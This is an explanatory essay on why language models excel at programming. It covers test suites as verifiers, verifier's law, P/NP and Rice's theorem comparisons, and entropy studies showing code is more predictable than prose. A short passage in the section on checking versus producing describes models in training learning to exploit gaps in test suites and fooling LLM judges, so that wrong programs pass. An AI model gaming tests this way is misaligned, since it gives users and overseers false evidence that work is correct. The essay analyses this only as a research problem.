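# Why language models are unusually good at writing software: formal syntax, automatic tests and checkable results

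## What is different about code, and how language models learn it

Large language models produce text by predicting it piece by piece. They answer questions, translate, summarise and write computer programs, and programming is one of the things they do best. A common explanation is that a programming language has an exact grammar and a defined meaning, and that a computer can run a program and compare the output with the right answer. Wombatech's *Why AI agents are so good at coding*, a column for software developers, argues that code either compiles or it doesn't, and that tests can then show whether it does what its author wanted.

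That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't separate several different causes. Models may also be good at code because it is abundant on the internet, profitable for AI companies and accessible entirely through a keyboard.

### Programs and how machines check them

The formal syntax of a programming language is the exact grammar that defines which strings of symbols count as programs. In Python, `sorted(xs)` is well formed, but `sorted(xs` lacks its closing bracket, so Python stops with an error before it runs any of the file. A person reading a letter, by contrast, fills in a missing comma without noticing.

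A programming language's semantics are the rules that determine what a valid program does when it runs. In Python, `sorted(xs)` must return a new list with the same items in ascending order, and every correct installation does this. Most everyday code gives the same output each time it runs on the same input. Exceptions include some C programs, whose behaviour the language leaves undefined, and programs that read the clock, whose results can change with the time.

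Many languages add a type system, a set of rules about which kinds of value may appear where that is checked before a program runs. If a program tries to sort a single number instead of a list, for example, a Java or Rust compiler, the tool that translates the program into a lower-level form for the machine, reports the mistake at this stage. Python normally relies on an interpreter, which carries out the program directly, so the mistake surfaces only when execution reaches the faulty line, unless the programmer has run a separate type checker. Either way, the programmer gets an error message that usually gives the line and the kind of fault.

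None of this machinery can check whether a program does what somebody wanted. That requires a specification, a statement of what the program is supposed to do. Most specifications are informal, such as a sentence in an email or a complaint from a user. Programmers turn part of the specification into a test suite, a set of inputs and expected results that a machine uses to check the program automatically. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026), a doctoral dissertation from Berkeley, groups tests with tools that time a program or record its inner workings, and calls them all executable specifications because each exposes the program's behaviour to an automated system.

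### One request, two programs

The English request "Return the second largest number in a list" has two possible answers for the list [5, 5, 3]. The answer is 5 if the two fives count separately and 3 if they count as one value. Many people would read the request without noticing the ambiguity.

A Python program has to either count duplicates or ignore them. `sorted(xs)[-2]` sorts the list in ascending order and takes the second-to-last item. `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` does the same after removing duplicates by turning the list into a set.

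| Input | `sorted(xs)[-2]` | `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | 2 | 2 |
| [5, 5, 3] | 5 | 3 |
| [5, 5] | 5 | error: only one item left |

Both programs satisfy the grammar and pass a type checker. Each has exactly one meaning, including the error in the last row. Both pass a test that inputs [1, 2, 3] and expects 2, but a test on [5, 5, 3] distinguishes them. The computer can compare the output with the expected result, but somebody must first decide, outside the program, whether that result should be 5 or 3.

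A test suite is one kind of verifier, which is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate answer. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. For example, if the user wanted 3, a suite with only the [1, 2, 3] test still accepts `sorted(xs)[-2]`. A false negative is a right answer that the verifier rejects, as when a test requires a function named `second_largest` although the user never specified a name.

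Compare a paragraph of advice. Someone asks whether to leave a secure job for a start-up, and a model writes 150 words in reply. Nobody can run the paragraph. Two sensible answers may recommend opposite things, and either could take any number of wordings. The company Synthesis AI, in a blog post on code models, makes the comparison directly: with open-ended text it is hard to establish which formulations are equivalent, so evaluators often fall back on asking people. There are just as many ways to write a program, but a test ignores the wording and looks only at what comes out. (The same post concedes that tests can rarely cover every case.)

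Graders of advice can work from a rubric, a list of criteria such as "takes the person's savings into account". This makes grading more uniform, but someone still has to judge whether each criterion is met. The results of the advice appear years later, if at all, and nobody can see how the other choice would have turned out. By contrast, the test on [5, 5, 3] takes a fraction of a second, and anyone can repeat it.

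### How a language model learns to program

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It generates text by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the end and repeating.

In pre-training, the first and largest stage of learning, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust its parameters to make the actual next tokens more probable. This lowers each token's surprisal, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. A token given a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token given one eighth has a surprisal of 3 bits. The average surprisal over a text is the text's entropy for that model, and it is low when the text is easy to predict.

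This procedure needs no built-in grammar. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) explains that such models emit code token by token and learn the rules of the language from data. Older programming aids had those rules built in. IntelliSense, which Microsoft introduced in 1996, analysed the code and looked up type information to suggest how a name might continue. *Vibe Coding*, a review of AI-assisted programming by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), describes a hard limit on what that design could generate. Even the statistical models that came before today's architecture were good at completing single tokens but could not compose new logic over several lines. Software tools therefore had exact grammars for decades without being able to program, so if formal syntax helps language models, it must help through what they learn.

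This changed with Codex, which OpenAI described in July 2021. According to Michels and colleagues, OpenAI further trained its general model GPT-3 on 159 gigabytes of Python, filtered from 54 million repositories (project folders) on the code-sharing site GitHub. It then tested the model on 164 hand-written problems, each with a hidden test suite. Codex reached a pass@1 of 28.8%, where pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled programs passes the tests. OpenAI was already using automatic tests to measure success, but it still trained the model by text prediction.

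Language models learn to predict vast amounts of source code as static text, but they get little supervision about how that code behaves when it runs. Jain's dissertation starts from this gap. A file that contains `sorted(xs)[-2]` does not normally record what the expression returns for [5, 5, 3]. Some text does help, such as tutorials that print outputs, test files that pair inputs with results, and error messages that people paste into forums. A model can learn a good deal of semantics from these scattered examples, but less directly than it learns syntax, which every line shows.

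Reinforcement learning can address the gap. The model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and developers adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Scores for conversation have often come from human preferences, but programs can be scored by running tests. Training with an automatic verifier like this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSWE, one of the systems in Jain's dissertation, was trained at this stage with a test suite as its only source of reward.

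Verifiers can also help after training. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reacts to the output over many steps. Michels and colleagues describe a developer giving the agent a task, after which it reads the repository, changes files, runs the tests and keeps going until it finishes or needs a person. A failed test at this stage changes only the answer the agent is working on, whereas a failed test during training changes the model itself.

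### How capable the models are

By late 2026 the best models could finish software tasks that take a human expert about a working week. This figure is a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs models on the same set and fits a curve of success against human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer tasks. Drawing on press coverage, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the update's main result as a time horizon of about a work week for models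 such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, doubling every 3.6 months. Some single projects are larger. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (March 2026) mentions a web browser, a C compiler and the port of a giant game, all very well-specified jobs that would take people weeks or months. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the company's newest models with helping its engineers through software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

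These results come mostly from work that a machine can score. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can evaluate, and it reports that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that mechanical scoring steers benchmarks towards cut-and-dried tasks, even within computer science. The internal data that Naam cites show more modest results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rate of 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to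 users. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they hand to agents, so the rise may not reflect improved ability alone. Such a change would less easily explain the gap between kinds of task. Digital, technical work is not necessarily easy for an agent, and any explanation of why models are good at code also has to account for the kinds of code they write poorly.

### Candidate explanations

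**Strict form makes code easy to predict.** After `sorted(xs` a Python program may continue with a closing bracket, a comma or an operator, but not with another bare name, and a model that has learned this can rule out many continuations. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) lists this kind of structure among the properties that might make code useful training material even for other tasks. It also lists quality, since programmers clean their code with linters (automatic style checkers) and bug-finding tools. That quality comes from checking, and much published code has also been through a compiler, so if code turns out to be more predictable than prose, grammar may be only part of the reason. Grammar also can't distinguish between the two programs for the second largest number, since both are grammatical.

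**Running code lets a model find errors as it works.** An agent can try its program on [5, 5, 3], see a 5 where it expected a 3, and revise the program. The error becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next step. If this feedback matters much, a model should do clearly better with an interpreter than without one, even with the same parameters.

**Tests supply a training signal.** In this account the model benefits from tests during training, so the benefit should persist when it writes a program in one attempt without running anything. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising *MIT Technology Review*, attributes gains in both coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, and describes the method as harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.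 The progress in mathematics cannot come from the strict form of programming languages alone, because a machine can check a numerical answer even when the working is in ordinary prose.

**Public code is plentiful**, as the collection used to train Codex shows. *Lean scaling*, an essay on how far models lag at writing provably correct software, repeats the common observation that models are better at the more common programming languages because there is more data. Formal syntax and checkable results don't explain why a model writes better Python than code in an obscure language, since both languages have exact grammars and programs that can be run. However, obscure languages may also have worse tools and fewer tests to train on.

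**Laboratories have invested heavily in coding.** Miessler (2026) says in *Coding is a Meta-Task* that they focus on it mainly because coding help is immediately useful to companies, and so makes money. On this view, models might be nearly as good at some other kind of work if it had received the same effort. But this explanation is hard to separate from the one based on tests, because a company that can measure progress automatically has a better reason to keep spending. Some of the investment may therefore have come about because code is easy to check.

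**The work is entirely digital.** Source files, documentation, error messages and the finished product are all on a computer, where an agent can reach them by typing commands, without needing a laboratory or a patient. But much of what a programmer knows is not in the files. METR notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations and tacit knowledge. Contracts, market reports and advertising copy are also digital, so if access were the main reason models are good at software, they should be about as good at those.

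## Theoretical arguments about checking and producing answers

If automatic tests explain why models program well, AI should also improve fast at other tasks where a machine can easily check the answers. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei reasons that a neural network improves through many small adjustments, and that a good check speeds up learning by letting developers make many of them, each based on plenty of information.

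Wei breaks verifiability into five properties, and code has them to different degrees.

| Property | What it requires | How code measures up |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees which answers are good | Only once someone has settled cases such as [5, 5, 3] |
| Fast | A check takes seconds | True of small functions; the full tests of a large system can take hours |
| Scalable | A machine can check many answers at once | Each attempt can run in its own copy of the project |
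| Low noise | The verdict closely follows the quality of the answer | Depends on the suite: gaps let wrong programs through, and fussy tests reject right ones |
| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many answers to one problem | A single pass or fail can't do this; running time or the share of tests passed can |

Code does best on speed and scale, which depend on machines, and less well on agreement and noise, which depend on the people who wrote the tests. On the last property, Wei concedes that most benchmarks mark answers only as right or wrong, and suggests averaging the marks over many problems. That average can rank models, but it doesn't show which of two failed programs came closer to being correct.

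Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Checking another person's program by reading it is tedious, and for some data-processing programs it takes as long as writing a new one. Once tests with good coverage exist, each further program takes almost no effort to check, which is very useful in training, where a model may attempt the same problem many times.

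Wei's main software example is a site like Instagram, which takes a team years to write but which, Wei argues, any layperson can quickly check. A layperson can see that a photo uploads, but not whether strangers can read private messages or whether the site would keep working under a sudden rush of users. Timbs separates checking from verifying for this reason in *Why Software Is Not an Easily Verifiable Domain*. Compilers, tests and proofs check software extremely well, but they don't establish that a team built the right system for the real world, or that it will stay right as the world changes.

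### Specifying and verifying

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, draws a similar rule from the history of automation in *Verifiability* (2025). He argues that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether someone could write down its steps, as they could for bookkeeping and typing. Developers of neural networks instead write down an objective, and training searches for a program that meets it, so the best predictor is now whether a machine can verify the result. For example, a machine can run a repaired program against its tests even though nobody can list the steps that turn an arbitrary bug report into a repair.

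Karpathy argues that a model can get very good at whatever it can practise, and that practice requires an environment that is resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts can be made; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. An ordinary software project meets all three conditions, because a developer can restore the files exactly, run a thousand copies and score them with tests. Some software work fails the first condition, because restoring the files doesn't undo emails sent to customers or charges to their cards. Where the conditions aren't met, Karpathy expects progress to depend on imitation or on skills that happen to carry over from other tasks.

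Neither list mentions formal syntax. Wei's main example is a geometry puzzle, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller ones. Google's AlphaEvolve system worked on it by guessing and checking. In both accounts, formal syntax helps only indirectly, by making it possible to run and test a program.

It also matters when the tests are available. *Rethinking Verifiability*, a blog post on these arguments, distinguishes problems whose answers anyone can check from training sets that developers can check because they have the answer key. Competition mathematics usually falls in the second group. The key makes answers easy to score during training, but someone with a new problem has no key, and checking a bare answer is then almost as hard as deriving it. Everyday programming often has the same problem. Training tasks come with tests, but a user gives the agent a sentence in English,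 and the agent has to infer what the tests would be.

### The comparison with NP

Computer scientists use two classes of problems, P and NP, to make "easy to check, hard to find" precise. Problems in P can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Problems in NP are those where a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. To check a completed 9 × 9 Sudoku, a computer looks at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Finding the solution can take a long search, and for larger grids the known methods need exponential time in the worst case. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* gives factoring as another example. An ordinary computer would take years to recover two 1024-bit primes from their product, but multiplying them to check the answer is very easy. If P and NP differ, as conjectured,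 some problems in NP cannot be solved in polynomial time.

Language models show some of the same pattern. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested models both as solvers and as checkers of solutions. Their accuracy at checking was high relative to their accuracy at solving for Sudoku and for 3SAT, a logic puzzle about satisfying many small conditions at once. This wasn't the case for matrix multiplication, which the paper explains by saying that there is no shortcut for checking a matrix product, but one does exist. To check whether *AB* = *C*, a computer can multiply both sides by a random vector and compare the results. This takes about *n*² steps for *n* × *n* matrices, instead of the *n*³ of the usual method, and repeating it makes a missed error very unlikely. How easy a task is to check therefore depends partly on the methods the checker can use. Two sets of ordinary mathematics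 problems were also easy to check relative to solving them, which the comparison with NP doesn't explain.

The comparison breaks down for test suites. A Sudoku grid that passes its 27 checks is correct, and no doubt remains. For any finite test suite, by contrast, it is easy to write a wrong program that passes:

`{(1, 2, 3): 2, (5, 5, 3): 3}[tuple(xs)]`

A program that only looks up the expected answers to two tests for the second largest distinct number passes both and fails on every other list. Testing every possible list is impractical. There are about 8 × 10²⁸ lists of three 32-bit integers, so testing them all at a billion per second would take about 2.5 trillion years.

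An input that produces a wrong output is a certificate that a program is faulty, and anyone can check it by rerunning the program. There is usually no comparably short evidence that a program is right on every input. A formal proof can show this, but only for the property stated in the theorem.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) links some checkable tasks to P and others to NP. It then proves that where people's judgements of the same answer irreducibly differ, no verifier with fixed verdicts can be perfectly accurate, however much computing power it has. If seven users in ten want a function to return 3 for [5, 5, 3] and the others want 5, any single test will be wrong for at least three in ten.

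### Rice's theorem

There is a limit to what a checker can determine by reading a program instead of running it. In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property, a result known as Rice's theorem. A semantic property concerns what a program does, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

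The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program returns the second largest number in a list. For any program *P*, we can build a new program that runs *P*, ignores the result, and then correctly returns the second largest number. The new program is correct if *P* stops, but never returns anything if *P* runs forever. Checking the new program would therefore show whether *P* stops, which Turing proved no procedure can do for every program.

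*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen Team, cites this theorem to support its view that a perfect verifier for coding agents is unrealistic. But the theorem only rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs. People can still prove a particular program correct, and practical tools avoid this limit by answering an easier question. A Java compiler rejects a program that would misuse a value in a branch that never runs, even though the program is harmless. A test with a ten-second limit runs a program for up to ten seconds to find out whether it stops in that time. Both give a definite answer but wrongly reject some programs. This tradeoff is often worthwhile in training, because a model can learn to write programs that the checker can accept.

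### Whether checking is easier than producing

Some researchers deny that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one. They suspect that the intuition comes from thinking about NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check by definition. As a counterexample, they note that anyone can write a program that halts, such as `print(1)`, but no general method can determine whether any given program halts.

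The usual reply is that this compares writing one program with checking all possible programs. `print(1)` is as easy to verify as it is to write. The difficulty arises only when the checker must judge every program anyone might submit, including programs designed to confuse it. A customer doesn't have to do that, because they can send back a program they can't follow and ask for a simpler one or an accompanying proof.

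Sending work back is less effective when a fault is hidden, because the customer may not notice it. The standard example is security, where writing a small program from safe parts is easier than certifying that a stranger's large program has no holes. Defenders of the intuition that checking is easier than producing answer that a claimed hole is easy to confirm by carrying out the attack, so a second AI system could look for holes and report them. This helps, but confirming individual holes doesn't show that none are left, just as passing tests doesn't show that a program has no faults.

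"Easier" can also mean either needing a shorter program or taking less time to run. *Rethinking Verifiability* notes that anyone with a verifier can build a generator by adding a short loop that tries candidates until one passes. The generator's program is then only slightly longer than the verifier's, but it may take too long to run to be practical. There is no equally general way to turn a generator into a verifier, because a generator that produces one good answer may not provide a way to identify others.

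For training, I find the sceptics' hostile submitter less far-fetched than it sounds.

A model can learn to exploit gaps in a test suite without anyone intending deceit. Training reinforces whatever the suite accepts, including wrong programs, so a model that tries many approaches will tend to find the gaps. The Qwen Team argues that optimisation widens the distance between a test and the intention behind it, and that for coding agents verification has become harder than generation. Much of that reversal comes from generation becoming easier. The team wants a verifier that is easy to run at scale, faithful to what the user meant and hard to exploit. In its assessment, unit tests are easy to run at scale and fairly robust but capture only a small part of the user's intent, language models acting as judges capture more but are easier to exploit, and expert reviewers are too scarce.

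### The cost of saying what is wanted

Even a perfect checker needs someone to decide what it should check. In *Verification is Not the Silver Bullet*, Keles (2025) argues that two people would never write exactly the same tests for the same system, because people choose which facts matter to them. Proofs have the same limitation, since even a perfect prover needs someone to supply the right theorem. A tool that translates English into formal statements may pick the wrong meaning where the English is vague. A prover could certify two different programs for finding the second largest number, each against its own theorem.

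*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models how much human effort a project requires. It treats the project as *E* separate decisions. A fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. Human effort is then roughly (ν + *c*) × *E*, where *c* covers checking, correcting mistakes and dividing up the work. Automatic tests can reduce *c*, but Liang argues that they don't change ν, because knowing whether an output is correct doesn't reveal what the correct output is. In a project with 1,000 decisions, 300 of them novel, a person would still have to specify those 300.

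Liang's own simulation is less strict. It sets effort per decision at ν(1 − 0.8*v*) + 0.05(1 − *v*) + 0.02, where *v* runs from 0 for no automatic checking to 1 for complete checking. For the same project, effort falls from 370 units to 80, and most of the reduction comes from the novel decisions, because an agent that can test its guesses corrects itself. The 0.8 is assumed, not measured, but it weakens the claim that checking doesn't reduce the effort of specification. Effort still grows in proportion to the size of the project, though Liang acknowledges that this follows almost directly from the assumptions.

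Whether tests save the user effort depends on where they come from. If the user has to write the test that expects 3 for [5, 5, 3], the work has only moved from the request to the test. The user does save effort if the test already exists. Porting an old program to a new language is a favourable case, because the old program's outputs show what the new one should do.

People may also recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats safe automation as depending on the cost of doing a task by machine and the cost of verifying the result. It observes that AI first spread through chat, images and short pieces of code, where people can judge an output in seconds. Someone can reject a picture without having described a better one. Liang would count each rejection as a further bit of specification, but it may take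 very little effort. With code, it is harder to notice that there is something to reject. A user who never tries a list with two fives, for example, won't see any error the program makes on one.

### Whether the law is testable

Part of verifier's law is close to true by definition. Wei treats being able to verify solutions as equivalent to being able to create a reinforcement learning environment. On that reading, the law means that a method which needs a reward works better where a reward is available. The law is also hard to disprove because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so a defender can say of any failure that the task wasn't solvable, or not yet.

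Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that these are easy to verify. But Wei adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. With few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, we can't conclude from these results that AI succeeded because the answers were easy to check.

Factoring is a problem for the short version of the law. Keles points out that multiplication checks an answer perfectly but doesn't show how far off a wrong answer is, so a model has nothing to improve on. Keles therefore proposes "verifiable progress" as the real requirement, which Wei's fifth property, continuous reward, already allows for. Wei's full list is thus a better guide than the short version. It also leads to a riskier prediction, that models should learn two equally checkable tasks at different speeds if only one gives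 credit for getting closer.

Karpathy (2026) has also since qualified the argument. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* gives a rough formula in which a model's strength in an area depends on the product of verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. Counting the letters in "strawberry" is trivial to verify, yet models were notorious for getting it wrong. The added factors account for such cases, but they make the argument harder to refute, because almost any failure can be attributed to low investment. They also bring back plentiful data and commercial effort as explanations for models' success at code.

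Verifiability can change as models improve. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, an essay from August 2026, gave 12 models three attempts each at reproducing an AI safety experiment and scored the programs against 14 requirements. Before GPT-5, almost every attempt failed overall, although the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The essay argues that in 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for automatic rewards, because the attempts were too poor for a verifier to tell apart. The checklist did register early progress, which somewhat weakens this argument, and the essay covers only one task. Still, anyone testing the law has to rate a task's verifiability before seeing models succeed at it, because rating it afterwards risks confirming the law automatically.

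Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, give a testable version of the argument. They compare two ways of training a model on people's preferences between answers. The first adjusts the model directly towards the preferred answers. The second trains a reward model to predict the preferences, then uses reinforcement learning to find answers that the reward model scores highly. The second method can't add information about the preferences, and the paper proves that under idealised conditions both methods lead to the same result when the reward model and the answering model can represent equivalent sets of functions. In practice, the second method often works better. After experiments on summarising text, Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a simple verifier is easier to learn than a complicated generator, and that the second method narrows the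 search to answers that some simple verifier would rate best.

If this argument is right, the advantage should shrink when the verifier is as complicated as the generator. Unlike a learned reward model, a test suite produces information that wasn't in the original data, because it runs each new program. Code could therefore benefit from reinforcement learning even when the verifier is no simpler than the generator. Researchers could separate the two effects by holding the programming task, the data and the computing budget fixed and varying only how simple, fast, noisy or graded the checks are.

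## Measurements of how predictable code is

If formal syntax explains why models are good at writing code, code should be easier to predict than prose. Researchers began measuring this years before models could write useful programs.

### Entropy in bits per token

For a text of *n* tokens, entropy is the average surprisal:

*H* = −(1/*n*) × Σ log₂ *p*(*t*ᵢ | the tokens before *t*ᵢ)

Suppose a model has read `sorted(xs` and the program continues with `)[-2`. With invented probabilities, the sum looks like this:

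| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| `)` | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| `[` | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| `-` | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| `2` | 1/4 | 2 bits |

The total is 8 bits over four tokens, so *H* is 2 bits per token. The perplexity is 2 raised to the power of *H*, which here is 2² = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

*Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu, 2018) describes code as 8 to 16 times more predictable than English. This ratio compares perplexities. A text with an entropy of 7 bits has a perplexity of 128. At 4 bits the perplexity is 16, or 8 times lower, and at 3 bits it is 8, or 16 times lower. The ratio doesn't mean that a model's best guess is right 8 times as often in code, which would be impossible if the guess were already right half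 the time in English.

### Code compared with prose

Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, first reported that code is more predictable than English. They used n-gram models, which predict each token from the few before it by counting how often sequences occur in the training text. If three particular tokens occur together 100 times, and a semicolon follows them 90 times, the model gives a semicolon a probability of about 0.9. The model has no grammatical rules and no information about what programs do.

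The team trained such models on 90% of the lines in a collection and tested them on the rest. They did this separately for ten Java projects, with comments removed, and for 3.8 million tokens of English. English entropy fell from about 10 bits when the model used single words to just under 8 bits when it used sequences of up to ten words. Java entropy followed a similar curve but was much lower, in some cases below 2 bits.

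This comparison favours code, because each Java model covered a single project while the English came from many writers on many subjects. Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019), in *Natural Software Revisited*, note that one English collection ranges from Saint Augustine to Oscar Wilde. They found that the English in technical discussions on the programmers' site Stack Overflow was about as repetitive as code.

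With current models, code is still easier to predict than technical writing. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, tested 80 models on text published in July 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it well, so they reported the number of bits needed as a percentage of the text's original size. For Google's Gemma-4-31B, the figures were:

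| Kind of text | Compressed size |
|---|---|
| C++ | 3.2% |
| JavaScript | 3.7% |
| Python | 4.2% |
| Mathematics papers | 6.0% |
| Computer science papers | 6.6% |
| News | 7.5% |
| Documentation in Markdown, a simple formatting language | 7.9% |
| English fiction | 9.2% |

All 25 models in the paper's main results compressed the three programming languages better than any kind of prose. Measuring compression against file size allows a fairer comparison between models than bits per token, because models divide text into tokens differently. However, source files contain a lot of indentation, which is very easy to predict and may account for some of the gap between code and prose.

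Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 small models on code. The models' prediction loss, a measure equivalent to entropy, was generally lower than that of comparable models trained on prose, but code needed more training data for a model of a given size. With the same amount of computation, a model trained on 150 tokens of code per parameter did better than a larger one trained on 20, the usual recommendation for prose. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model learns the common patterns early and must then train on a lot of repetitive code to find anything new. The large amount of public code may therefore matter more because code is so predictable.

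### A measure that gives the opposite result

Febres, Jaffé and Gershenson (2013), in *Complexity measurement of natural and artificial languages*, found higher entropy in code. They compared 49 programs with 156 English and 158 Spanish texts, using this formula:

*h* = −Σ (*f*/*L*) × log_*D* (*f*/*L*)

Here *L* is the length of the text in words, *D* is the number of distinct words, and *f* is how often each distinct word occurs. The formula ignores word order. In the text "a b a b a b a b", each word makes up half the total, so *h* takes its maximum value of 1. But a model that uses the preceding words soon predicts the rest perfectly, so its entropy falls towards zero.

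The measures also have different scales. Febres and colleagues use *D* as the base of the logarithm, which expresses entropy as a fraction of the maximum possible with that vocabulary, and programs have small vocabularies. According to the paper's fitted curves, an English text of 10,000 words has about 1,800 distinct words and an *h* of 0.77, while a program of that length has about 620 and an *h* of 0.78. In bits per word, however, English is higher, at 8.3 compared with 7.2 for code. The result therefore doesn't contradict Hindle and colleagues. Programs use their small vocabularies fairly evenly, but that evenness is a poor measure of how easy the next word is to guess.

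### How much of the gap comes from grammar

Hindle and colleagues compared entropy within and across Java projects to test their suspicion that Java's simple grammar might explain their result. If it did, a model trained on one project should predict another equally well, but entropy was always lower within a project than across projects. The journal version of *On the Naturalness of Software* reports a similar pattern for groups of Ubuntu applications, where entropy was 3 to 4.5 bits within an application area such as email or graphics and typically 5 to 5.5 bits across areas. Projects evidently have their own patterns, but this test doesn't measure how much the grammar contributes.

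Casalnuovo and colleagues tried to measure how much of code's predictability comes from its grammar. They collected 12 to 19 million tokens in each of five programming languages, and about 17 million each of English, German and Spanish. From the code they removed keywords, operators and punctuation, leaving mainly the names of variables, functions and types, and values such as numbers. From English they removed punctuation and 196 function words such as "the" and "of". If the removed tokens caused the gap in predictability between code and English, removing them should have narrowed it.

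The difference from English grew instead. The table gives its typical size, measured with an LSTM, a kind of neural network common before today's models.

| Language | Bits below English, all tokens | Bits below English, content words only |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| Ruby | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| C | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Haskell | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| Clojure | 3.1 | 5.4 |

German and Spanish were within about 0.2 bits of English.

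Deleting the keywords doesn't remove all of the grammar's influence, though. One of the paper's examples of stripped Java includes `ByteArrayOutputStream out ByteArrayOutputStream`. The name appears twice because Java's rules traditionally required programmers to state a variable's type and then repeat it when creating the object. This repetition can't be the whole explanation, because Ruby has no such declarations and its gap grew even more.

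Measured predictability also depends on what researchers remove from the text. Rahman and colleagues removed syntax tokens too and found code only slightly more predictable than English. Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, attribute the disagreement to a different way of removing syntax from the two kinds of text.

A second experiment in the 2018 paper gave the model the grammar in advance, using parse trees, which are diagrams of how the parts of a sentence or program fit together. The English trees came from the Penn Treebank, a collection that linguists had corrected by hand, and the Java trees came from a parser. Casalnuovo and colleagues wrote each tree out as a sequence, with grammatical labels ahead of the words, and measured entropy on the words alone. The labels might already indicate that a noun or a variable name came next, so the model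 only had to predict which one.

With the larger LSTM, the gap between Java and English was about 3.4 bits on plain text and 0.8 to 0.9 bits with the syntax trees. The grammar completely determined 23% of the Java tokens, mostly brackets and dots, compared with about 5% of the English tokens. The paper concludes that grammar explains some but not all of the gap. The trees removed about three-quarters of the gap in this test, but a tree also records which structures the writer chose from those the grammar allows, so not all of that reduction is due to the grammar's rules.

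Comparisons between programming languages are less clear. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained 420 small models on seven languages and estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited data and model size. C# had the lowest, followed by Java and Rust, while Python had the highest. They attribute the lower losses to strict type systems. However, when they later trained models on a single language with a fixed amount of data, Java had the highest loss of the seven. Haskell also fits this explanation poorly. It has a very strict type system, but under the simpler models in the 2018 study, its predictability was the closest to English of the five languages tested. Haskell programs are compact, and strict rules may not make a text predictable if they also let programmers leave out routine code.

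### Repetition by choice

Casalnuovo and colleagues suggest that programmers also repeat themselves deliberately, because code is hard to read and write and mistakes are costly. If so, English written under similar pressure should look more like code. They tested this on essays by learners of English, US federal law, NASA directives and recipes, with novels and plays for comparison. These are the LSTM results, measured against the Brown corpus, a balanced collection of general English, and against a smaller sample of Java:

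| Kind of English | Bits below general English | Bits above Java |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| US federal law | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Essays by Chinese learners | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Essays by mostly Korean learners | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| NASA directives | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Shakespeare | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Science fiction novels | 2.0 | 4.1 |

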